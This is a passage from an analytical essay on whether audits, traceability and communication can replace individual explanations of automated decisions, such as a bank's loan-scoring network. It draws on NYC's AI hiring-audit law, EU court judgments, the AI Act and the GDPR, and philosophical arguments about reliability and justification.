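It is hard to tell how many employers comply. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students look for audits and notices from 391 employers, and they found audits from 18 and notices from 13. The other employers weren't necessarily breaking the law, which covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Employers decide for themselves whether they use a tool in one of these ways, so an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether one was required, even if they know which software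 the employer uses.

Employers also had a financial reason not to publish an audit that showed a disparity. Fines could reach $1,500 a day, or $547,500 over a year, but the published audit might lead to a discrimination case that cost more.

In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) examined every published audit they could find up to November 2024, a total of 116 audits in 44 reports. In 53% of the audits, at least one group had an impact ratio below 0.8. This is useful information that no rejected candidate could have worked out alone. It is less alarming than it sounds, because each audit covers many groups and one low ratio is enough to put an audit in the 53%. In 13 reports that Wright's team had collected earlier, 96% of the 386 ratios were above 0.8.

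The audits had serious gaps, though. In 83% of them, the auditors didn't know the race or sex of some applicants. Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much this could matter. If x applicants are missing this information and all of them belong to one group, that group's true selection rate lies between two bounds:

selected / (applied + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (selected + x) / (applied + x)

Suppose the earlier example of 100 men and 100 women also included 20 applicants whose sex the auditor didn't know. If all 20 were women, the women's selection rate could be anywhere from 40/120 to 60/120, and their impact ratio from 0.67 to 1. Across the published audits that gave enough information, the lower bound was below 0.8 for 70% of the ratios. That is a worst case, and the share fell to 28% when Gerchick and colleagues assumed that the missing applicants resembled the rest.

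Some of the data had little to do with real hiring. The rules let auditors use test data when an employer has too few real cases, and some auditors made up candidates' scores with a random number generator. Auditors may also pool data from several employers that use the same tool, so a company can publish an audit that includes few or none of its own candidates. Traceability was also poor. In 86% of the audits, Gerchick and colleagues couldn't find the date when the employer first used the tool, although the law requires it, and some employers overwrote the old audit with the new one at the same web address.

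People still made large claims. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", but the public version of the audit apparently didn't include the number of applicants in each group.

In the latest official review, published in December 2025, the State Comptroller called enforcement of New York City's AI hiring law "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection found one problem in the published audits of 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The staff also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 helpline, and 75% of them never reached the department, a serious weakness in a system that relies on complaints.

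The department accepted most of the recommendations and has since become more active. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), another law firm's briefing, describes a new commissioner, a larger budget, more staff and a research division, with algorithmic decisions among the priorities. Better enforcement could fix a good deal, and so could the changes Gerchick and colleagues recommend, such as a public archive of all audits and a version number for every tool. A rejected candidate could then find a sound audit of the right tool, but would still not learn why the tool had rejected them.

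The public may not see an audit. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) notes that organisations don't always have to disclose audit reports, which also makes it harder for auditors to learn from one another.

### Communication: what the system is for and when to distrust it

Communication starts with the developer, who should tell customers what the system is for, how accurate it is and where it tends to fail. The customer, here the bank, should pass the relevant information on to its staff and applicants. Loan officers probably gain the most. If they know the network is unreliable for self-employed applicants, they can examine those applications more closely.

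Developers often leave out information about a model's interpretability and the uses it isn't suitable for. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 model cards, the documents that accompany models on the sharing site Hugging Face. More than 90% included the model's architecture and test results, but only about 60% covered unsuitable uses, and fewer than 20% gave details on interpretability. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) checked inventories of the components of Hugging Face models and found that the description was often filled in but rarely meaningful.

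The largest AI companies have become less open by one measure. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 developers of general-purpose models on 100 indicators. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, when IBM scored 95 and xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. New indicators and a different set of companies may explain part of the fall, but some companies had also stopped publishing information they used to disclose. AI21 Labs, for example, no longer reported how much computing power it used for training.

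Most companies published test results, but none adequately disclosed how much the test material overlapped with the training data. A model can score well on questions that were in its training data, so a bank that chose a language model based on its published accuracy might find it much less accurate on real loan applications.

People affected by a decision also have to find the information and be able to act on it. Consumer Reports' *New Research*, an account of a study of the New York law by Cornell University, Data & Society and Consumer Reports, concludes that the law can't rely on job seekers to find what employers publish, let alone use it. Even after finding the notice, many candidates can avoid the tool only by not applying. DLA Piper describes a right to "opt out" by requesting another selection process, but Wright and colleagues point out that employers don't have to offer one unless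 another law requires it, for instance because of a disability.

### Whose questions get an answer

In the loan case, the three measures would help the four people or bodies to very different degrees, even if the bank carried out all three well.

| Who | Traceability | Audit | Communication | Still unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant | Whether the bank had the right details | How often the bank refuses creditworthy people | That a model produced the score, and what it is for | Why 0.30? What would have got me to 0.50? |
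| Loan officer | Where each detail in the file came from | Which kinds of applicant the network misjudges most | When to distrust a score | Is this score one of the wrong ones? |
| Auditor | Whether the 0.30 is reproducible | Error rates, overall and by group | Claims to test | Very little, given enough access and data |
| Court | What the bank did, and when | Whether one group fared worse | What the bank knew and told people | Did an unlawful factor cause this refusal? |

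The measures help the auditor most because they were designed around an auditor's work. They give the court useful evidence, but a disparity between groups doesn't prove that this applicant would have got the loan if they had belonged to the other group. The applicant, who is the only one of the four to have lost anything, gets the least help from them.

### Helping the 200 without explaining the score

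The bank can still help some of the people it wrongly refused, even if it never works out how the network reached their scores.

The simplest remedy is to correct the data. The bank shows the applicant the details it used, and the applicant notices a debt they have already repaid. The bank removes the debt and runs the application again. With low debt and a short time in the job, the score is 0.55, and the applicant gets the loan. This remedy doesn't require anyone to know how the network weighs debt, but the bank must have kept the inputs and be willing to show them. It also doesn't help applicants whose details were already correct.

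Those applicants need a fresh decision from a person. A loan officer who hasn't seen the 0.30 score reads the file and decides for reasons they can state. If the officer also refuses, the applicant can at least contest the real reasons for the new decision. If the officer sees the score first, they may do little more than confirm it.

The number of people this helps depends heavily on who asks. Suppose the bank refused 1,000 applicants, of whom 200 were creditworthy, and the officers would approve half of those 200 and 5% of the other 800. If they review every refusal, 100 creditworthy people get loans, and the bank makes 40 loans that go bad. If only one refused applicant in ten asks for a review, and creditworthy people are no more likely to ask than anyone else, about 10 of the 200 get a loan. Given how few job seekers can make use of New York's notices, a bank that wants this remedy to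 work should review refusals without waiting for applicants to ask.

The bank can also rerun the application with changed inputs, such as a lower debt, which comes close to giving an output explanation. If the bank has retrained the network since it scored the applicant, the old and current versions could give different answers. The old version helps the applicant understand the refusal, and the current one helps them decide whether to apply again. The bank therefore needs good version records and should tell the applicant which version it used.

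## Whether respect for fundamental rights can take the place of an explanation

The compliance officer decided that the bank's network respected fundamental rights because its error rates were similar for men and women and for the larger ethnic groups. This checks for discrimination, but the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights also contains other rights, such as the right to an effective remedy. A refused applicant may not be able to use that right without knowing why they scored 0.30. If so, the bank would have to explain the score in order to respect fundamental rights, and respect for those rights could not take the place of an explanation.

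### A condition that can require the missing explanation

The argument has five steps:

1. Under the EU guidelines, traceability, auditability and communication can stand in for an explanation only if the system as a whole respects fundamental rights.
2. Those rights include the right to an effective remedy. Article 47 of the Charter lets people go to court over violations of their rights under EU law, and the court has to be able to do something about them.
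3. People can't challenge some decisions effectively without the reasons for the decision in their own case.
4. Logs, audits and general descriptions don't contain those reasons.
5. For decisions of this kind, the condition therefore fails exactly when the explanation is missing.

The guidelines accept the second step. They describe explicability as closely linked to the rights relating to justice in Article 47, and treat the ability to contest a decision and seek redress as part of fairness. The fourth step is mostly true, although a log may expose a simple mistake in the data.

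Article 47 guarantees a way to enforce rights under EU law, but it doesn't give anyone a right to a loan. The applicant would need to rely on another EU right, such as data protection or freedom from discrimination.

Most of the disagreement is about the third step, particularly how many decisions need individual reasons and how detailed those reasons must be. Two judgments of the Court of Justice of the EU, whose interpretations of EU law bind national courts, help answer both questions.

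### Flagged air passengers

Airlines that fly between the EU and other countries must send their booking data to a national unit. The unit compares the data with police databases and a set of criteria to find people who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime. The Ligue des droits humains, a Belgian human rights group, challenged Belgium's law on this. On 21 June 2022, the Court of Justice of the EU upheld the EU directive behind the law but limited what the units can do. *Regulating algorithmic discrimination through adjudication* (2023) calls the judgment a landmark.

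The directive requires the criteria to be "pre-determined". In paragraph 194, the Court took this to rule out machine learning systems that can change the criteria or their weights without human intervention or review. In paragraph 195, it added that AI's opacity might make it impossible to understand why a program had flagged a passenger. Using such a program could then deprive passengers of their right to an effective remedy under Article 47.

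This is very close to the circularity argument, but the Court was cautious. It wrote that opacity "may" deprive people of a remedy, and its ban depends on the word "pre-determined" in one directive. The ban is also aimed at systems that rewrite their own criteria, whereas the bank's network stays the same until somebody retrains it, so a ban worded like this one might not cover it. The Court's point about opacity applies equally to the bank's network, because a network that never changes can still be impossible to understand.

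Brouwer, in Verfassungsblog's *Challenging Bias and Discrimination in Automated Border Decisions* (2023), explains that the Court required that passengers be able to understand how the criteria and the programs work, so that they can decide whether it is worth going to court. The authorities don't necessarily have to reveal the criteria at that stage. If the case goes to court, both the judge and the passenger must be able to examine all the grounds and evidence for the decision, with an exception for state security. Brouwer asks how someone who couldn't board a flight is supposed to judge their chances, or spot discrimination, without knowing the criteria. The objection is fair, because people have to decide whether to sue before they get the information they need to make that decision.

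The Court also required staff to review every match themselves and to look for false positives and discriminatory results. A reviewer who can't tell why the program flagged someone would find this difficult.

Part of the reasoning came from an earlier case, *R.N.N.S.*, about people who were refused visas because another EU country had objected. The authorities generally didn't tell applicants which country had objected or why, which Brouwer compares to a black box. The Court held that applicants must be able to find out the reasons, relying partly on the right to good administration in Article 41 of the Charter, which includes a duty to give reasons. Article 41 covers only EU institutions, but the Court treats the duty as a general principle that also binds national authorities when they apply EU law.

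The circularity argument is therefore strongest against public authorities. A benefits office that applies EU law, unlike the bank, has a general duty to give people reasons, whether or not they go to court. It can't give any if the only ground for its decision is a score that nobody can explain.

### A refused phone contract

The second judgment is about a private company. In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer called CK in the court papers. Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit agency, had automatically rated her as not creditworthy enough. When she asked how, the agency told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". Yet the information it gave her suggested that her credit was very good.

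The data protection authority ordered the agency to explain, and the agency replied that the details were a trade secret. A federal court ruled against the agency in October 2019, but it provided nothing more, and the city of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the agency had already done enough. CK went to court again. The Vienna court appointed an expert, who thought CK should get the data the agency had used, the formula, the value it had assigned her for each factor and the ranges within which people got the same value. The expert also wanted the agency to list other scores from the six months before and after, so that CK could check whether the explanation was true.

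The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice of the EU how much of this was required by EU law, and the Court answered in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, entitles people who face certain fully automated decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court held that this is a genuine right to an explanation, covering both how the mechanism works and the result it gave. Its main reason was that the GDPR also lets people contest these decisions, which they can't do properly without understanding the reasons for them. The third step of the circularity argument is therefore settled law for these decisions.

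The organisation has to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data. It doesn't have to disclose the algorithm, and a complex formula, a detailed account of every step or a complete log of the bank's network wouldn't be enough, because none of these is concise and intelligible. But the organisation still has to explain the calculation, however complex it is.

The Court of Justice of the EU also said, as an example, that the Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. This is a counterfactual, and the bank already has one, since it knows that the applicant would have got the loan if their debt had been low.

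An opaque model can therefore pass the Court's test, at least when it uses an ordinary application form. The "actually applied" requirement is harder to meet, because an explanation can sound sensible without matching what the model did. The agency's own account is an example. If the agency got one result by weighting CK's data equally and the phone company received another, the agency has to explain the difference. A bank that passed on a language model's stated reasons without testing them would take a similar risk.

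A counterfactual alone may not be enough, since people must also be able to understand which of their data the system used. The Court of Justice of the EU's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025) adds that they must be able to understand how those data "have been used".

The judgment makes no exception for models that can't be explained even in this limited way. An organisation that let such a model make these decisions would probably break the law, however good its records and audits were. The EU guidelines could let the same organisation offer substitutes for an explanation.

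| | *Ligue des droits humains* (2022) | *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Public authorities | A private company |
| Where the right comes from | The passenger data directive and Article 47 | The GDPR |
| What the person must learn | How the criteria and programs work; in court, normally all the grounds and evidence | The procedure and principles actually applied to their data |
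| What can stay undisclosed | The criteria, before a court case | The algorithm |
| Effect on opaque models | Rules out self-learning systems that change their criteria without human review | Rules out no type of model, but complexity is no excuse |

### When a person is involved in the decision

The GDPR's right to an explanation is fairly narrow, covering only decisions based "solely" on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. The EU Court of Justice widened this in 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. *Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO* (Wendehorst and Dorffner, 2025), a legal opinion for Austria's social ministry, explains that a credit score is itself an automated decision if the company that receives it relies on it heavily when deciding whether to sign a contract.

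The applicant probably has a right to an explanation if the bank's loan officers simply follow the score, but probably not if they really examine each file and have the authority to disagree. Wendehorst and Dorffner note a widely held view that the GDPR largely fails to address automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine's suggestion. If an officer reviews every file conscientiously but is swayed by the score each time, applicants could therefore have no right to an explanation under the GDPR.

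### Replies to the argument

Defenders of the EU rule can reply that the experts were writing about ethics. The guidelines distinguish fundamental rights as enforceable law from the same rights as moral claims that everyone has, and use the term in the moral sense. A system could then fall short of Article 47 as the courts interpret it and still meet the condition. This reading is correct, but it doesn't help the bank much. The experts' moral idea of fairness includes contesting decisions and seeking redress, and people need to know the reasons for a decision before they can do either, whether or not a judge is involved. Ethics is also supposed to require more than the law does, so it would be strange if the moral version of a right were weaker than the legal one.

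Another reply is that most rights have limits. Under Article 52 of the Charter, a law can restrict a right if the restriction is necessary and proportionate and respects the right's essence. A tax authority, for instance, might keep some details of its fraud checks secret so that fraudsters can't evade them. The Court of Justice of the EU accepted that trade secrets and other people's data can limit what someone like CK learns. But it rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access when this would reveal a trade secret, because somebody has to weigh the interests in each case. It also repeated that weighing them shouldn't lead to a refusal to provide any information.

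These limits justify shortening an explanation more easily than omitting it. A bank that can't explain an applicant's score restricted everyone's explanations when it chose the model. It didn't weigh that particular applicant's interests against anything.

A court can also examine material that the applicant isn't allowed to see. When a company claims a trade secret, it has to give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much to pass on. *ZZ*, an earlier case about expelling someone on national security grounds, set out a similar procedure. The government has to prove to an independent judge that full disclosure would harm security.

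That is a good answer to secrecy, but it helps little with opacity, because a judge who receives the bank's network gets only a huge list of weights. The judge could appoint an expert to run the application again with different details. But the bank could have done the same and given the applicant an explanation without a court case.

The strongest reply is that some decisions need no individual reasons. If a school allocates its last places by lottery, parents can check that the draw was fair, and there is nothing else to explain. If a speed camera records a car at 70 in a 50 zone, the driver doesn't need to know how the sensor arrived at 70. They can contest the reading using the photograph and the camera's calibration record, which are the kind of evidence that traceability and audits provide. In both cases, people can compare the output with a fact or a fixed procedure. The loan applicant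 can't check the 0.30 this way, because nobody will ever find out whether they would have repaid.

Finally, "the system as a whole" could include the bank's staff. If a loan officer who hasn't seen the score makes a new decision on every refused application, the applicant can contest the officer's reasons and a court can review them, so the remedy works even though the network remains unexplained.

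The circularity argument therefore defeats the EU rule only where an output effectively settles a serious decision against someone, no independent fact can show whether the output was right, and nobody decides the case afresh. Examples are an automated loan refusal and a refusal of parole that rests on a risk score. In such cases, records and audits can't meet the condition that the experts attached to their use.

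### Which violations show up in the results

Even where the argument doesn't apply, somebody has to establish that the system respects rights. An auditor can find some violations by looking only at which people got which outcomes, but can't detect others without knowing the reasons for those outcomes.

Indirect discrimination is the easiest to find this way. It occurs when a rule that looks neutral puts one group at a particular disadvantage without a good justification, whether or not anyone intended it. If the bank's network refuses 12% of creditworthy people in group B and 4% in group A, the figures are strong evidence of it. But the bank could try to justify the difference, and a court can't assess the justification without knowing which factor is responsible, since debt would be much easier to defend than a postcode. Brouwer gives the example of the Dutch child benefits scandal, in which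 the tax authorities' automated risk assessment used criteria such as dual nationality and postcode, and the selection could be both directly and indirectly discriminatory.

Group figures also don't identify the people who were harmed. In the earlier example, the bank refuses 240 creditworthy people in group B, 160 of them because of the higher rate. Each of the 240 can say that there is roughly a two in three chance that they would otherwise have got the loan, but none can show that they are one of the 160. To identify the 160, an expert would have to find the factor responsible and rerun each application without it.

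| Possible violation | Can results alone show it? | What else is needed |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect discrimination | Often, with enough cases and data on who belongs to which group | The factor responsible, and any justification for it |
| Direct discrimination against one person | No, though they may raise a suspicion | A rerun with the characteristic changed, or the reasons |
| A decision based on wrong data | No | The data the organisation used |
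| Unlawful use of sensitive data | Rarely | Records of the inputs, and tests for details that stand in for the sensitive ones |
| No effective remedy | No | What the person learned, and whether a court could review the decision |

The last row matters most for the EU rule. A network could be right 99% of the time, with equal error rates for every group, and still leave everyone it wrongly refused without a usable remedy. Reading a single refusal letter might reveal this problem, which outcome testing could not detect.

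Discrimination law gives clearer guidance than the EU guidelines do about who has to prove that a system respects rights. In *Danfoss* (1989), men at a Danish company earned nearly 7% more than women on average, and employees couldn't tell how the company had calculated their pay supplements. The Court held that when a pay system totally lacks transparency, and figures for a fairly large number of employees show that women earn less, the employer has to prove that it isn't discriminating. By the same logic, a bank with error rates of 12% and 4% would have to account for the difference, and it would probably lose if it couldn't explain its network.

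But an applicant first needs the figures, which the bank holds. In *Meister* (2012), a rejected job applicant wanted to know whether the employer had hired someone else and on what criteria. The Court decided that she had no right to this information, although an employer's refusal to disclose anything can count as evidence against the employer.

The bank may not have the figures either if it doesn't record its customers' ethnicity. Since July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) has allowed companies to process such sensitive data in exceptional cases, when they strictly need it to detect and correct bias. This permission doesn't require a bank that uses a model someone else developed to look for bias. The regulation also lets bodies that protect fundamental rights request a company's AI documentation through the market surveillance authority, which could help an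 equality body investigate on applicants' behalf.

### The AI Act requires both

The AI Act, the EU's 2024 general law on AI, provides for both a rights assessment of the system and an explanation to the individual, and doing one doesn't excuse an organisation from the other.

Article 27 requires some organisations to assess a high-risk system's impact on fundamental rights before they first use it. It covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI to assess people's credit or to price their life or health insurance. The bank would have to describe how it will use the network, whom the network is likely to affect, what harm it could do them and how staff will oversee it. The bank would also have to plan what to do if something goes wrong, including how to handle complaints, and notify the market surveillance authority of the assessment's results.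 The assessment could easily reveal that refused applicants have no way to contest a score, but none of them would learn from it why they were refused.

Article 86 of the AI Act gives individuals a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It covers decisions based on the output of high-risk systems listed in Annex III, which includes credit scoring. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. According to Wendehorst and Dorffner, this is the only right of its kind in the Act. The European Parliament added it fairly late, and neither the Commission's proposal nor the Council's initial position contained anything similar.

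The main advantage of Article 86 over the GDPR is that the decision doesn't have to be fully automated. Wendehorst and Dorffner think that the article covers any use of an output that is likely to influence the decision substantially. A conscientious loan officer who is swayed by the 0.30 would therefore owe the applicant an explanation under the AI Act, though not under the GDPR. Wendehorst and Dorffner also conclude that a bank using a high-risk system can't escape Article 86 by claiming that it gave the output only a minor role, even though systems on the list don't count as high-risk if they have no substantial influence on decisions.

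It is less clear how much the bank would have to explain. "The main elements of the decision" could mean only the score of 0.30 and the threshold of 0.50. But the preamble to the AI Act says the explanation should give people a basis for exercising their rights, and those two numbers wouldn't do that. The Court interpreted the GDPR's equally vague wording in light of its purpose, so it would probably expect more here too.

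### Whether Article 86 already applies

The AI Act's general starting date was 2 August 2026. Shortly before then, the EU postponed many of the duties for high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* lists the new dates but doesn't mention Article 86, so the starting date for that article has to come from the amended Article 113, which sets the Act's dates.

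Under that text, Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III apply to Annex III systems only from 2 December 2027. Article 27 is in Section 3, so the bank doesn't yet have to carry out a rights assessment. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, which Article 113 doesn't postpone, so it has formally applied since 2 August 2026. The *Article 86* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives the same date.

Article 86 may not help anyone in practice yet, because it covers only high-risk systems and the EU has postponed Section 1, which contains the rule that classifies Annex III systems as high-risk. A bank could argue that no system is legally high-risk until December 2027.

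The other obstacle is Article 111, which Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 also amended. If a high-risk system was on the market or in use before the postponed date, the AI Act applies to the companies that supply and use it only if its design changes significantly on or after that date. This exemption covers the whole Act except the bans on certain practices, so it seems to include Article 86. Every credit-scoring system now in use started before December 2027, so under a literal reading, Article 86 can't apply to any of them yet. Tech Policy Press' *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*, written before the postponement was final, calls the treatment of existing systems a structural gap in the law.

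An applicant could reply that the EU left Article 86 off the list of postponed rules, and that Annex III already names credit scoring. They could add that the exemption was meant to save companies from redesigning and recertifying existing products, and explaining a decision doesn't usually require either. These are reasonable arguments, but the wording of Article 111 favours the bank. The exemption could last well beyond 2027 for a bank that never significantly changes its network, and it isn't obvious whether retraining counts as a significant change. Systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030.

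### The GDPR's rules may change

For now, the refused applicant should rely mainly on the GDPR. If the decision was fully automated, Article 15 gives them the same right to an explanation that CK won. Articles 13 and 14 require the bank to provide similar information without being asked. Article 22 allows fully automated decisions with significant effects only when a contract makes them necessary, a law authorises them or the person has explicitly consented. Where the bank relies on a contract or on consent, it must at least let the applicant give their point of view, contest the decision and have a person intervene.

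In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 in a package to simplify the EU's digital laws. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that this would move the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. Member states' governments seemed to have doubts as well. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reports that the governments' first draft, the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (20 February 2026), appeared to have dropped the changes to the structure of Article 22.

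None of this is law yet. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) press release announced the governments' agreed position on 21 October, and White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reported the next day that this position would go into negotiations with the Parliament and the Commission. The existing Article 22 applies until they adopt a new text. A new text would mainly affect when a bank can automate a decision, but it could also affect explanations, because Article 15 defines the decisions it covers by referring to Article 22.

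The applicant may also have a newer right to an explanation under the EU's 2023 consumer credit directive, which national laws were due to apply from 20 November 2026. When a creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing of personal data, the consumer is entitled to a clear explanation of how the lender made the assessment, including the logic of the automated processing, even if a loan officer makes the final decision. But the directive doesn't cover mortgages, so it wouldn't help someone who lost a house because a bank refused them a mortgage.

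## Whether a reliable and justified system still owes an explanation

Suppose no law gave the refused applicant a right to an explanation. The bank could still defend its decision by saying that the network makes fewer mistakes than its loan officers did, that it treats different groups alike, and that it is reasonable to refuse people who are unlikely to repay. Some philosophers think this kind of defence can be enough, even if nobody learns why the applicant scored 0.30. Others think the bank would still owe something to the applicant, or at least to the loan officer who has to use the score.

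### Drugs that work for unknown reasons

In 2019, the philosopher Alex John London compared opaque AI to drugs that doctors trusted without knowing how they worked. Buijsman quotes two of London's examples. Doctors prescribed aspirin as a painkiller for nearly a century without understanding its mechanism, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century, though why it works is still unclear. They had good grounds to prescribe both because they had evidence that the drugs helped.

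A convincing explanation can do harm. Surgeons long preferred to remove as much breast tissue as possible because they believed this made cancer less likely to return, but clinical trials later showed they were wrong. London concludes that testing a system matters more than explaining it when people understand the underlying causes poorly. If a hospital chose a less accurate system because it was easier to explain, some patients' diseases would go undiagnosed.

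London would let hospitals use each system only for the task it had been tested for and passed, just as regulators approve a drug for particular conditions. If a model predicts pneumonia deaths under existing care, a hospital couldn't use it to decide who needs that care.

Buijsman replies that a drug is different from the decision to prescribe it. A doctor who can't explain how lithium works can still explain why they prescribed it, for example because it helped patients with similar symptoms in trials. A diagnostic network takes over part of the doctor's job, and people expect reasons for that part. Buijsman adds that the surgeons' mistake shows how much damage bad reasons can do, so it helps to know someone's reasons.

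The comparison with aspirin is weaker still for loans. A patient with a headache soon finds out whether the aspirin worked, but a refused applicant never finds out whether the network was right. Doctor and patient also want the same result, whereas a network that suits the bank may refuse many creditworthy people, because the bank loses much more on a bad loan than on a good customer it turns away.

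Babic and colleagues use the example of paracetamol to point out that people trust a drug largely because they trust the institutions that tested and approved it. If the public thought the American drug regulator did not care about patients' safety, its approval would reassure nobody. A bank that tests its own network lacks independent approval, much like a drug company that approves its own drugs.

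### How reliable, and for which applicants?

Durán and Jongsma (2021) base a similar argument on reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs, even if the believer cannot explain how the process works. A doctor would therefore be justified in trusting the chemotherapy dose that a reliable system recommends.

In *Accuracy is not all you need!*, Buijsman explains that reliability depends on how experts built and maintain a system, and on whether its output is a sensible guide to the decision, as well as on its test scores. Software that rated people's criminality from photographs of their faces might do well in tests, but it would still fail this standard because experts know that facial structure doesn't indicate criminality. The standard is a useful safeguard, but it works in that example because everyone knows what the software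 looks at. If a neural network that assesses loan applications receives an applicant's address along with thirty other details, experts can't judge whether it uses the address sensibly until somebody finds out how the network uses it.

Durán and Jongsma doubt that explanation methods could help. They argue that showing that a method describes the network correctly would take another method, which would itself need checking, and so on without end. Buijsman answers that the chain can stop, because a counterfactual explanation correctly identifies a change to the input that alters the output, and rerunning the network would confirm this.

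A bigger difficulty for the reliability argument is that a network's reliability depends on the set of cases over which it is measured. The bank's network is right about 92% of applicants. But in the earlier example, 200 of the 1,000 people it refused were creditworthy, so only 80% of its refusals were correct. For refused applicants who are self-employed, the figure might be 60%. The theory doesn't determine which of these figures to use in judging whether the belief that a particular applicant won't repay is justified, which philosophers call the generality problem. A narrower group is usually more relevant to the applicant, but it contains fewer past cases to measure.

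Buijsman makes a related point about unusual cases. Software can warn the bank that an application looks unlike those in the training data, but the bank can't tell from the warning whether the network handled the application sensibly. Someone who knew how the network had reached the score would have a better chance of telling.

Even a justified belief that the applicant won't repay doesn't settle how the bank may treat them. To fill this gap for the critics, Buijsman borrows the idea of imperfect procedural justice from the political philosopher John Rawls. A criminal trial is a just procedure if it convicts the guilty and frees the innocent often enough, and a verdict is justified if the court followed the procedure. On this view, a bank that applied a reliable network consistently would have treated even the 200 justly. Other philosophers of law disagree, arguing that defendants should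 be able to speak for themselves even when the court would reach the right verdict without hearing them.

### Judging a system by what it does

Elanor Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, also recommends looking at outcomes, but starts from what people want explanations for. They want to check whether decisions are fair, keep some control over their own lives and notice when a system harms society. For these purposes, an explanation must identify something that made a difference to the decision, in the right amount of detail. An applicant who is refused a mortgage because of their short loan history may learn enough from that reason to plan their next step. Someone checking for fairness also needs to know why loan history counts, because it might show that a person handles credit responsibly or only that they are well off.

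Taylor sees three obstacles to a right to explanations of this kind. Such explanations may be impossible to extract from a complicated system. They sometimes require asking the system for its own reasons, which Taylor compares to asking a cloud why it rained. They would also expose companies to far more scrutiny than bank managers ever faced. Taylor therefore suggests asking about the effects of automated decisions, such as whether they consistently favour the rich or make it harder for poor people to get ahead.

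A loan network's decisions are easier to explain than those of many other systems. The bank can change details of an application and run it again to find differences that affected the decision. The people who put loan history on the form also have reasons for counting it, even though the network has none. Taylor considers this possibility but objects that companies usually keep such reasons private. That seems a better argument for requiring disclosure than for giving up on explanations.

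Like audits, a focus on outcomes is much less useful to an applicant who wants to know what to change before applying again. Taylor admits it is unclear how well it would protect this kind of control, and leaves the problem to a more developed proposal.

### Motives, reasons and a kidney queue

Babic and colleagues think a bank needs more than a reliable system to make loan decisions. In their view, people can be entitled to reasons for serious decisions like these, but the reasons should justify the decision rather than explain what caused it.

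The argument relies on a distinction between motivating reasons, which move someone to act, and normative reasons, which count in favour of an action. In one example, John gives blood because he wants to know whether he has an infectious disease and expects the blood service to test for it. This motivating reason fully explains what he did. But John knows his doctor could test him without putting anyone else at risk, so he doesn't have a good normative reason to give blood.

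The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Methods such as LIME and SHAP promise the motivating reasons behind an output but usually fail to provide them.
2. To judge whether a decision was acceptable, people need normative reasons, and they can do without motivating ones.
3. Normative reasons don't depend on what caused the decision, so people can give them even when the system is opaque.
4. People can therefore trust a reliable system whose decisions they can justify, even if nobody can explain it.

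The main support for the second step is an analogy with American appeals courts. An appeals judge normally accepts the facts as the trial court found them, then checks whether the trial judge made legal errors and gave sound reasons. The appeals judge may suspect that a trial judge who used to be a prosecutor is too favourable to the police, but the appeal is about the reasons in the written opinion. The trial judge may not even know their own true motives.

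Babic and colleagues then imagine an algorithm that ranks patients waiting for a kidney. Tom, a patient low in the queue, demands to know why. They would answer with moral reasoning about how much he needs a kidney, how likely the transplant is to succeed, how well he would cope with surgery and how many years of good health he could expect, compared with other patients. They would also allow for rules that hold whatever the consequences, such as a rule against considering Tom's race.

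In an extreme version, the queue consists of 50 young, healthy Black patients and 50 older White patients in poor health. The algorithm gives the first 50 places to the White patients, and Tom, who is Black, comes 57th. Babic and colleagues find it hard to see how anyone could justify this. But if coin flips had determined the order, they add, someone who cared only about a neutral process could defend the result, while someone who cared about the distribution of kidneys could still object.

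They don't choose between the two standards. They suggest that a lottery might be a fair way to distribute scarce vaccines in an emergency, but would normally be a bad way to distribute kidneys. In practice, the standards are harder to separate than the example implies. A random process would put all 50 White patients first about once in 10²⁹ attempts, so anyone who saw that result would have excellent reason to doubt the process was random.

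A good distribution can also hide a bad process. Suppose a hospital treats the sickest flu patients first, and treats 60 White patients and 15 Black patients. Embarrassed by the disparity, it switches to treating the poorest first, and treats 15 White patients and 60 Black patients, which brings the total to 75 in each group. Babic and colleagues describe a similar switch, without the numbers. They think the hospital should at least disclose the change and may have to justify it, and they conclude that a justification can rest on the process, its outcomes or both.

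### A justified system can make an unjustified decision

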